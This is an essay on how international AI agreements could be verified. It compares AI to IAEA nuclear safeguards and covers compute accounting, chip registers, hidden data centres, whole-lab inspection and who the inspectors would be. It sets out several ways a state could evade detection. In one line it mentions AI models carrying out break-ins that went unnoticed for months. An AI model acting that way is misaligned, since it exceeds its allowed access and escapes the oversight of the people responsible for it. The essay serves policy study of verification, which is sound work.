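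| Declared clusters did no large undeclared jobs | Train a second model at night | Iraq's secret work at Tuwaitha |
| No large undeclared clusters exist | Build a hidden data centre | Tarmiya |

A sensible cheat will try to evade whichever of these four checks is weakest. If three would catch a violation 90% of the time and the fourth only 20%, the whole system has about a 20% chance of catching that cheat. Iraq exploited the weakest check in nuclear safeguards in the 1980s by building at undeclared sites.

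### Six layers

Baker and colleagues describe six sets of methods, which they call layers. Each layer could in principle cover all four checks, so if one fails, the others can serve as backup.

| Layer | What it observes | What it assumes | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code and data that a chip runs | Nobody can secretly disable the features | Early versions in use, probably not secure enough |
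| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Taps see enough traffic and can read it | Best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use, heat and electromagnetic signals | Inspectors can predict what a declared job should look like | Methods of analysis incomplete |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Somebody knows and will talk | Could start soon, reliability unclear |
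| Staff interviews | What staff give away under questioning | A group cannot keep up a false story | Could start soon, reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages, hacked computers | Agencies find the violation and share it | Already exists, reliability unclear |

Security features in chips offer the most direct way to check declared training. Secure boot allows a chip to run only approved system software, which can sign a record of the code and data that produced a model. Confidential Computing should let an inspector test a company's model without seeing it. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential tests with Anthropic.

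This layer's weakness is that the same chip does the work and reports on it. IAEA inspectors test an operator's scales for a similar reason. A government may also distrust the foreign company that made the chip. Such features have a poor record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after selling the chip. Baker and colleagues roughly estimate that replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

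Network taps avoid this problem because they sit outside the chips. Chips working on the same model constantly exchange data, and a tap would record a random sample of it. Inspectors could then compare the sample with the traffic the declared job should produce. They could fit some taps to existing equipment, but capturing everything that passes between chips would mean redesigning proprietary hardware. The owner would also have to leave the traffic unencrypted or hand over the encryption key.

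*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes tapping a cluster to record all the data that enters and leaves it, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The recordings would give inspectors raw evidence of how the owner used the cluster, but they would still need other methods to decide whether it matched the owner's declaration.

An analog sensor such as a power meter shows how hard the chips worked but little about what they were doing, so Baker and colleagues combine sensors with partial re-running. Inspectors would pick random stretches of a declared training run, repeat them on a separate cluster and check whether the results roughly match. The inspectors would supply and guard the machines in that cluster, while the inspected side would control what information left the building. A cheat might still fabricate records that pass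 this test, and defences against this are incomplete.

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. In such a programme, staff would see some of their employer's declarations, meet inspectors regularly in person, and be able to report violations anonymously or for a reward. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. But a government could limit a forbidden project to a few people it had vetted and monitored, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

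Interviews are meant to get information from people who do not intend to reveal any. Groups can rehearse a false story, as staff at Tuwaitha did, but may struggle to keep it consistent. In Iraq, questioning worked best after inspectors had learned enough to ask about details, which suggests that AI inspectors should examine the computing records before interviewing engineers.

The sixth layer, national intelligence, can work without the inspected state's consent. Baker and colleagues would leave it to governments, because an international body that spied would expose its members to new risks. UNSCOM's experience supports this view. But Iraq also gives some reason to doubt that governments would find undeclared training, since Western agencies missed its calutrons until after the war.

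Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent, but that seems too generous for the three that depend on people. If only fifty loyal engineers know about a secret project, there may be no whistleblower, no useful interview and no informant, all for the same reason. Intelligence agencies could still intercept messages, but otherwise these layers would tend to fail together, like repeated inspections of the same list of sites. The technical layers are further from ready, but they are worth developing because they would fail for different reasons.

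### A balance for computing

Power meters and other sensors would also allow inspectors to do something close to a nuclear material balance. They would estimate how many operations a cluster performed and subtract what the declared jobs required. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. The total is

operations = chips × top speed × share of top speed achieved × time.

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and the chips average 40% of that speed over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds).

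100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

If the declared jobs needed 2.6 × 10^26 operations, about 0.5 × 10^26 are unaccounted for, or 16% of the total. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), the most powerful models of 2024 each took roughly 10^25 operations to train, so the unaccounted-for operations would have been enough to train about five of them.

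Before accusing anyone, inspectors would have to be sure of the 40% figure. If the chips had really averaged 33.4%, the total would be 2.6 × 10^26 and nothing would be missing. With a measurement uncertainty of 3% (one standard deviation), a 16% gap is more than five standard deviations and needs an explanation. With an uncertainty of 10%, the same gap is only 1.6 standard deviations, which is weak evidence. For comparison, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.5% at a plant that makes plutonium fuel. Baker and colleagues accept that sensor measurements will have sizeable errors, and recommend sensors mainly for agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

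A hidden job would also take chip time away from the declared jobs, which would then seem to have run unusually slowly. The chips would have used more power than the declared jobs needed, and more than if they had been idle for the extra time. To hide this, a cheat would have to overstate how much computing the declared jobs needed, in a way that held up when the jobs were re-run.

Inspectors also cannot remeasure a finished computation as they could a container of plutonium, because it leaves only the records that someone kept. If the meters were off for a month, nobody could reconstruct with any confidence which computations had run.

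### How large would a hidden site be?

A perfect compute balance would cover only declared clusters, just as the accounts at Tuwaitha said nothing about Tarmiya. To get a sense of what inspectors would be looking for elsewhere, suppose a government secretly wants to train a model with 10^26 operations in 180 days, or about 15.6 million seconds. With the same chips, working at 40% of their top speed, it would need

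10^26 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 15.6 million) ≈ 16,000 chips.

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site needs about 22 megawatts. It would need substantial power lines and give off a lot of heat. An oversized power supply was one of the first things inspectors found odd at Tarmiya.

Wasil and colleagues survey ten ways to detect violations, including infrared images, electricity data, customs records and reports of suspicious payments. They also describe ways to evade each of these. A government could put the data centre underground or inside a power station, pump the heat into a large body of water, and buy the chips through shell companies. But these precautions could attract attention. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies know how to build a data centre underwater, so hiring one would create new witnesses.

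*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says detection is possible at a scale of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is smaller than the hidden site in the example. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip with about the speed assumed here.) But the figure comes from a single analysis that did not establish the smallest site that could be found, and the paper acknowledges that active concealment needs more study. Iraq disguised its calutron plants, so a test on sites that nobody had tried to hide would be weak evidence that a site hidden by a determined government could be found.

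The estimate also changes a great deal if the government is patient, finds a more efficient algorithm or divides the work between several sites.

| Version of the example | Chips at each site | Power at each site |
|---|---|---|
| One site for 180 days | 16,000 | 22 MW |
| One site for 360 days | 8,000 | 11 MW |
| One site for 180 days, with an algorithm that needs half the operations | 8,000 | 11 MW |
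| Ten sites for 180 days | 1,600 | 2.2 MW |
| Ten sites for 360 days, with the better algorithm | 400 | 0.6 MW |

The last two rows assume that distant sites can work together without losing efficiency. Some efficiency is still lost today, but Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately plan for a future in which the losses are minimal. Rules and inspections would then have to reach small data centres as well as large ones. Better algorithms cause a deeper problem, because a limit on operations becomes easier to break in secret every time somebody finds a way to train the same model with fewer operations. Baker and colleagues do not think verification can hold back a given level of AI indefinitely, but they think it could give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before others can build them. If governments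 needed longer, they could also restrict chip production, at considerable cost.

### Counting the chips

Tracking chips may be easier than finding buildings. Baker and colleagues suggest following random samples of AI chips from the factory to their destruction. Chips can be counted individually, like sealed fuel assemblies, so in principle the records should match the inventory exactly.

Suppose a register lists 2 million chips, and a government has moved 16,000 of them, or 0.8%, to a secret site. Inspectors ask to see 300 chips from the register, chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them is missing is

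1 − 0.992^300 ≈ 91%.

Checking 600 chips would raise this to about 99%. The figure would be the same whether the government had put the missing chips in one building or ten. Inspectors would need to follow up on a missing chip, since somebody might only have lost it or thrown it away. Each chip would also need an identifier that is hard to forge.

This method has the same weakness as nuclear accounts, because a sample from the register cannot reveal a chip that nobody registered. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. The 16,000 chips in the example are about 1% of that. Any agreement would also begin with millions of chips already in use. New chips should be easier to register, since only a few companies can make advanced ones and inspectors could count them at the factory. Iraq made almost all its calutron parts itself, but few governments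 could do the same with AI chips.

Some of this tracking could begin without a treaty. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and needs to know where they end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that could be in place in about a year. These cover whether chips are still where the exporter said they would be, whether the buyer is legitimate, and whether anyone is using the chips for a prohibited purpose. Government officials, exporters or accredited auditors could carry them out. Avellar and Grunewald think the same methods could later help monitor an international agreement. That would fit Baker's advice to start with an incomplete system, although a country subject to export controls may not see them as a neutral place to start.

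### How soon could this work?

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments cannot verify rules on data centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. Their plan has two main parts. Data centres would install hardware built only for verification, and governments would set up another data centre that all sides had inspected and trusted. Confidential material could go there for testing, and only the agreed results would come out.

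This is close to the off-chip layers and trusted clusters of Baker and colleagues. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Miles Brundage is an author of both papers. Harack and colleagues do consider a hard version of the problem. Besides distributed training, they also assume fast-improving algorithms, secret use of AI by armies and spy agencies, and a treaty that may have to cover even those uses. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where they expect verification to remain limited even after five years.

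Technical plans like these must also be acceptable to both Washington and Beijing. On 24 November 2026 a group of Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They draw on past cooperation to explore how far the two countries could work together on verification, and examine how broad aims could become specific claims that somebody could check. They also discuss three approaches that could complement one another: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by the names, oversight probably corresponds to inspections and interviews, proof to signed records and re-running, and infrastructure to monitoring the chips and data centres. The group is more cautious about timing than Harack and colleagues, noting that the methods vary in maturity and that finding ones both countries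 can accept will take more research, testing and talks with officials and companies.

Choosing which claims to verify is also a practical problem. Amodo, a group that builds verification tools, explains in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that some tools can check several rules while others work for only one. A company might claim, for example, that it is running a specific model that has passed certain tests, or that its training is following agreed code and data. Amodo wants companies and governments to decide which claims matter most, since the answer determines what engineers should build. The IAEA's choice was easier because its inspectors knew from the beginning that they were looking for uranium and plutonium.

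Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) takes the nuclear comparison furthest. She looks for an AI version of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to assess states, and judges how feasible each version would be technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon.

Her example of high feasibility is a database of public information. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check and correct the entries. Independent researchers could build one for AI without permission. She rates voluntary reporting as medium because AI companies already publish system cards and could add details such as incidents and computing use. Her example of low feasibility is an itemised list of all the hardware in a data centre, modelled on the inventories that nuclear plants submit. No authority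 exists that could require companies to submit such a list.

Krawec ranks the tools by how easily they could be adopted, and ranking them by what they could prove would nearly reverse the order. Without the inventory, inspectors have nothing to sample and no balance to calculate. Voluntary reports let the company choose what to disclose. A public database could lead inspectors to ask useful questions, as press reports about Iraq might have done in the 1980s, but they could seldom answer those questions with it. Krawec recommends using several kinds of information together, as the IAEA does, so that inspectors can find errors in each by checking it against the others. For now, inspectors using an AI database would mostly be comparing companies' announcements with other public sources.

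## What access would AI inspectors need, and how could secrets be protected?

Chip registers and power meters can show that a company's computers did more work than it declared, but they reveal little about what its researchers are trying to build. To learn that directly, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, an arrangement it calls Whole-Lab Inspection.

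### Inspectors inside a rival's companies

The inspectors would have broad physical access to offices and data centres, and could question staff. They could also read but not change internal communications, work logs, code and computing records. They would see about as much as the company's head of security does. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments, so giving inspectors this access would mostly mean sharing existing records.

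Inspectors could start with the jobs that used the most computing power and check whether each was research into more capable models. According to AI Frontiers, inspectors could enforce rules that no power meter could check, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves. They could also enforce limits on post-training, the later stage of training that improves a model's skills in areas such as coding.

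AI Frontiers argues that human inspectors need no new technology and could check compliance while engineers develop better tools. The proposal is a reply to people who think a slowdown must wait for hardware that can prove compliance without revealing secrets. Such hardware is years away, and a determined state might still defeat it, for instance by extracting its cryptographic keys or using a laser to flip bits in a chip. Starting with human inspectors makes sense, since nuclear inspectors audited ledgers for decades before environmental sampling became routine.

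But the inspectors would rely heavily on records that the company produces, and read-only access to a log is useful only if the log is complete. Anthropic had all its own records and still missed its models' break-ins for up to three months. A company with its government's help could also move forbidden work to machines that keep no logs. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors could search the company's files with either the company's own AI agents or trusted AI systems from outside. The outside systems are the better option, because using the company's agents would give it control over part of its own inspection.

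AI Frontiers plays down the loss of trade secrets because rival states can already steal them. Staff change jobs, publish research and post breakthroughs on Slack, and spies can bribe employees or hack networks. This is partly right, but a thief gets only some of the information and may be caught, while an inspector could legally see everything, including the company's security weaknesses. Anthropic withholds the design of its models even from METR's embedded evaluators, but Whole-Lab Inspection would open the company's code to officials of a rival government.

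AI Frontiers also points out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. That precedent is limited, because an inspector can count warheads without learning how they work. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, describe another Cold War arrangement, in which thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. For thirteen years they looked for banned missiles in every truck that left the factory. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, and neither side had to show the other its engineers' correspondence.

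### Why evidence of compliance gives secrets away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies their argument to AI. A state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when outside methods such as satellites cannot determine whether the rival is complying, and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work go on side by side.

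Missile silos are fairly easy to inspect because they are large, immobile and hard to mistake for anything else. Fermenters are harder, since they can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents in a plant full of unrelated commercial secrets. Daley places AI computing between the two. A big cluster needs conspicuous amounts of power and cooling, but the same chips may serve a commercial product, an intelligence agency and a military programme. Inspectors who wanted only to measure one training run might also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

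A simple model shows when a deal is possible. Let *a* be the amount of access, *d(a)* the chance that inspectors catch a violation, and *s(a)* the harm that the inspected state suffers from what they learn. The two sides can agree only if some level of access satisfies both

d(a) ≥ D and s(a) ≤ V,

where *D* is the lowest chance of detection that the inspecting side will accept and *V* is what the agreement is worth to the inspected side. Both *d* and *s* rise with access, so there may be no level that works.

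Governments choose *D* for political as well as technical reasons. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspectors.

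### Separating the signal from the secret

Daley's main requirement, which he calls filterability, is that the evidence of compliance be separable from everything else, both technically and under the inspecting body's rules. A promise from inspectors to ignore what they are not supposed to see is not enough. The inspected party must also be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Such a check might have settled the charge that American agents used UNSCOM's equipment to spy on Iraq.

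Suppose a device attached to a cluster answers only one question, whether any training run was larger than a given size. A single yes or no reveals very little. But if inspectors can choose a new size each time they ask, ten answers can narrow the size of the largest run to one of

2^10 = 1,024 ranges.

The rules therefore have to limit the questions as well as the answers. Daley wants engineers to test how much a system leaks under repeated questioning and when a rival combines the answers with other data. He cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but calls it conjecture that a whole inspection system could do the same against a hostile state.

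Better analysis tools make secrets harder to protect. A series of bland compliance reports may reveal how often a company runs experiments, and records of chip failures may reveal how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst who combines these records with data on power use, satellite images, job advertisements and chip purchases might work out when the next model is due. A rival can also store the data and analyse it years later with AI systems that do not exist yet, so the inspected state has to guess what those systems will be able to infer.

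In the model above, better tools raise *d* and *s* together. Daley fears a loop in which the inspected state hands over less data for fear of spying. The other side is then less sure of compliance and demands more access, which makes that fear worse. This loop is plausible but not inevitable, because a better detector could also give inspectors the same assurance from less data. The inspected state would benefit only if the rules then required inspectors to collect less.

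### An unexplained block of computation

Daley tests his ideas on an imagined agreement under which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Suppose the limit is 10^25 operations. The compute balance worked out earlier for a cluster of 100,000 chips left about 5 × 10^25 operations unexplained over 90 days. Suppose also that the owner says the military used that computing time and refuses to say what for.

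Inspectors do not need to know what it was for. They need to know whether any single training run went over the limit, and they could ask for managed access, the kind of limited inspection that the Additional Protocol allows. They might begin by asking how many chips the military used. If the owner says 16,000 for the whole period, the answer fits the gap:

16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 5 × 10^25 operations.

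Those chips, working together, could have completed one run five times larger than the limit. They could not have broken the limit if they were split into eight separate groups of 2,000, because each group could have done only about 6 × 10^24 operations. Inspectors might therefore be able to answer the question from the wiring, without reading any code.

| What inspectors could ask for | What the owner could keep hidden | What it would settle | What it would still reveal |
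|---|---|---|---|
| A new check of the meters and of the assumed 40% speed | The content of every job | Whether the gap is real | How efficiently the chips run |
| A walk along the racks to trace the cables | Screens, labels and the names of users | Whether the groups are connected now | How many chips the military has, and their layout |
| Readings from sealed meters on any links between the groups | The content of the traffic | Whether the groups worked together earlier | When the military was busy |
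| A re-run of samples from the largest jobs on a cluster both sides trust | Everything except a yes or no | Whether a job was a training run over the limit | Very little, if the cluster is secure |

The cables show only how the chips are connected on the day of the visit, and the owner could have rearranged them the week before. The sealed meters solve this only if somebody installed them before the dispute began. They also matter because groups may be able to train a model together over ordinary network links. Without the meters, inspectors would have to ask for the re-run, and the military might well refuse to let its jobs leave the building, even encrypted.

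Inspectors would then have to report that the question was still open. A refusal would not prove a violation, since Iraq kept inspectors out of some buildings to protect Saddam Hussein rather than to hide weapons. Daley wants the parties to agree beforehand on responses such as tougher inspections or the suspension of market access. Even an owner that cooperates fully will have told a rival that the military uses 16,000 chips at this site, and managed access cannot hide that.

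Timing is a further difficulty. The 16,000 chips would reach the limit after

10^25 / (16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days.

If inspectors drew up a balance every 90 days, they might not detect the run until long after the company had finished the model and copied it. By then, as Daley observes, they could provide information but no warning. To detect the run in time, they would need a new balance at least every two weeks or so, but they would also learn more about the military's schedule from the more frequent readings.

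### Who should the inspectors be?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied how earlier treaties dealt with this question. They used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University that covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties, dated from 1959 to 2015. They distinguish three types of inspector: states that inspect each other, a new organisation created by the treaty, and an existing organisation.

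In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases and used an organisation's inspectors in 4.9%. Treaties with more parties used an organisation's inspectors in 47.4% of cases. Organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. All ten clauses in which states promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and similar national surveillance were in two-party treaties.

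Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate. The data support this less strongly than their paper suggests, because more than half of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties did not use an organisation's inspectors. The figures also show what states agreed to, not how often the mechanisms worked. For a deal between Washington and Beijing alone, the precedents support using inspectors from the two countries, as in Whole-Lab Inspection.

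The proposed inspectorate has three layers. First, a global network would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports, cloud computing use and any data that companies volunteered. Second, inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and others when the network detected an anomaly or a member state asked. Third, an unexplained pattern of computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. Under existing treaties, such an inspection requires one state to accuse another, which states often do not do when the suspect has a powerful patron.

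Automatic triggers would get around this reluctance, but somebody has to set them. Suppose the inspectorate draws up monthly balances for 200 data centres and investigates every gap of more than two standard deviations. About 2.3% of honest balances would exceed that by chance:

200 × 12 × 0.023 ≈ 55 false alarms a year.

A trigger set at three standard deviations would cause only about three false alarms a year, but it would miss smaller violations. Governments unwilling to accuse an ally could still argue for a high trigger, so political disputes would shift from whether to make an accusation to where to set the trigger.

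The four main candidates for the job have different weaknesses.

| Inspectors | Expertise | Pay | Independence | Risk of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival states | Can send their best specialists | Each government pays its own | Strong motive to find cheating, and perhaps to exaggerate it | Highest, because a competitor sees everything first-hand |
| A new international body | Would have to recruit from the AI industry | Probably far below industry pay | Easiest for both sides to believe | Depends on its staff and its control of data |
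| National institutes | Already test advanced models in the United States and Britain | Limited by public budgets | May favour their own country's companies | Low at home, high if they inspect abroad |
| Private auditors | Several already work inside AI companies | Donations or clients' fees | Depends on who chooses and pays them | One auditor may see several competitors' secrets |

Pay would be a serious problem for an international body. Inspectors at the IAEA and at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also makes its inspectors leave after seven years, so it loses experienced staff. An AI inspectorate with the same rule would keep sending people who know several companies' secrets back onto the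 job market.

National institutes have a head start but little money or power. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre at $15 million. That would pay for 30 engineers at $500,000 each and leave nothing for computers. Britain's equivalent has almost $90 million. China has no specialised central body of this kind.

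Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the officials who understand advanced models best usually have the least power over them. The American centre has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but these are all voluntary, and it cannot stop a release. In April 2026, the White House pushed out the centre's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. A body that a government can so easily stop from publishing would struggle to convince Beijing that American companies were keeping an agreement.

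Countries without leading AI companies may be better placed to inspect. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that Australia has no such company to favour and no advanced AI programme that could benefit from stolen secrets. It concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral, so it proposes that Australia contribute to a multilateral body. Australia's AI Safety Institute has no explicit mandate for verification.

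Private auditors such as METR have the skills, but so far the companies decide whether to let them in. Neither government would be likely to accept the other's private firms as the only check on a treaty. In the agreement Daley imagines, both countries run a technical secretariat that would receive a narrow set of records and request managed access when something looked wrong. This seems the best compromise for a first agreement, because each side could put its own experts on the staff without giving the other unrestricted access to its laboratories.

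### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The United States and China are a long way from designing a secretariat. Their first official talks on AI were in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel did not continue after the American administration changed, according to Asia Society. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither the dialogue nor the channel has any means of verification or enforcement. It compares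 them to the Cold War hotline, which helped the superpowers talk in a crisis but did not limit their weapons.

Public statements since October have not changed this. In early November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the lead American official in the talks, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). On 19 November Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen and called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

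The next day Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. ("SI", for superintelligence, is Trump's preferred term for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Compliance would be very hard to check, since an inspector looking at a weapons system could not easily tell whether a human would make the decision in a war.

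The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026). Even the incident channel lacks a reliable supply of information. Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, which might therefore have nothing to pass on.

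Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks that binding agreements are probably out of reach for now, and that each country should work on safety for its own reasons. He still sees value in talking. American officials cannot take China's word that it tests for a danger, but they can usually tell from a detailed conversation whether their counterparts have thought about it seriously. This is useful evidence, though a well-prepared official could know a lot about tests his country does not run.

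Neither government seems eager for the slowdown that Whole-Lab Inspection is meant to enforce. At the November summit Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although Mint cites a report that he had also said both leaders want regulations. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* describes a forum in Hong Kong where leading Chinese experts rejected calls from Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down. One of them, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said development comes before everything else. Another, Gong Ke, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports.

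Gong's proposal would at least provide information to send through the incident channel. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects could also grow into the joint trials that Daley recommends. In these trials, experts from both countries would measure what a monitoring system can detect and what it leaks. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban before governments had agreed on a treaty, and it took them two decades. Daley thinks that would be too slow for AI and suggests short rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially or separately in each country.

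## Where does the comparison between AI and nuclear safeguards fail?

Many people who want international inspection of AI call for an "IAEA for AI". The idea goes back at least to May 2023, when Sam Altman and two of his OpenAI co-founders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems. An international authority would inspect any project above a set level of capability or computing power, test whether it met safety standards, and restrict its deployment if necessary. They hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make this workable. Companies could adopt some of the rules voluntarily first, and individual countries could follow.

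Altman repeated the suggestion in New Delhi in February 2026 (AFP, *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation*, 2026). In September he and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, where Amodei asked for systems that would let states verify each other's commitments (Zee News, *'Too powerful, too intimidating'*). In October about 400 scientists called for an international body to set standards for containing AI models with advanced hacking skills and keep a registry of serious incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026).

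People use the phrase "IAEA for AI" to mean at least three things. Altman meant a new institution. Researchers such as Krawec are more interested in borrowing the IAEA's tools, which governments or private auditors could use without one. The third meaning is the principle behind both, that somebody independent should check what developers report. A single country can apply that principle at home. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. An objection that rules out a new institution may therefore not apply to the principle.

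### Chips have many lawful uses

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former senior official at the US Department of Energy, thinks the comparison fails "where it matters most". In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he argues that nuclear inspectors can look for special materials and distinctive plants, whereas AI chips are on general sale. He writes that, from outside, a data centre training a language model looks just like one forecasting the weather.

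Inspectors could infer less from finding undeclared AI chips than from finding undeclared weapon-grade uranium. Both technologies have lawful uses. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, and IAEA inspectors spend most of their time on material that states are allowed to have. But hardly anyone needs weapon-grade uranium for a civilian purpose, so finding it in an undeclared building is strong evidence of a weapons programme. Finding 10,000 chips there would show only that somebody had failed to declare them. An agreement could make that a violation in itself, but inspectors would still have to learn what the chips had been used for, not just count them, and this would put more secrets at risk. Independent checks are still useful, since an owner with nothing to hide needs some way to show it.

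Koonin's own example is a model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. He says that a credit card and a cloud account are enough for a determined developer. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. If the model learned from 15 trillion tokens, the total would be

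6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

That would keep 1,000 of the chips assumed earlier busy for about six months. At $30,000 each, they would cost $30 million to buy. Renting them would cost more than most credit cards allow, and the cloud company would have a record of the customer. But the run would fall below the limit of 10^25 operations in the earlier example, so inspectors enforcing that limit would have no reason to look at it. Koonin is right that rules for the largest training runs would miss a lot of capable AI.

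### A copied model leaves nothing missing

A material balance works because removing plutonium from a plant reduces the amount left there. Copying a model's weights (the file of its learned parameters) leaves the original in place, so inspectors could check the inventory every day and never find anything missing. Stored at two bytes per parameter, Koonin's model takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket drive.

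Inspectors also cannot take a dangerous model away. The IAEA removed Iraq's highly enriched uranium from the country, but developers cannot recall model weights that have left their control, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out. Inspectors would struggle to verify a government's claim that it had deleted every copy of a banned model, much as they struggled to verify Iraq's claim that it had poured away its anthrax.

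Nuclear safeguards never controlled knowledge either. The IAEA accepted that it could not rule out hidden copies of Iraq's weapon designs, and concentrated on uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make. The equivalent in AI is the training run, which needs a large physical site for weeks or months.

This reply is only partly right. A bomb design is useless without fissile material, but anyone with a copied model needs only enough chips to run it, far fewer than it took to train. Inspectors would therefore have to start early, by checking training and the security of the weights. Once a company has published a model's weights, inspectors there can't stop the model from spreading.

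### Nobody can weigh a capability

Inspectors who weigh the same container of uranium should get nearly the same answer, but evaluators who test the same AI model may not, because the result depends on the tasks they set, the tools they give the model and how long they let it work. There is also less agreement about what evaluators should look for. Wasil (2024) notes in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the bombs dropped in the Second World War had made the nuclear danger obvious before governments created the IAEA. Experts still argue about whether and when advanced AI might pose a comparable threat.

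Nuclear verification also involves judgement. The IAEA's significant quantities, for example, are partly conventions. Intentions are even harder for inspectors to judge. Miles Brundage, who led the work on frontier AI audits, considered this problem during the bombing of Iran and called it the "last mile" in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*. Most people agreed on how much uranium Iran was enriching, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether it had decided to build a weapon. Brundage expects something similar with AI. Inspectors might monitor the ten largest data centres and still not find out that a company had turned off a safety feature because it slowed the company's automated research.

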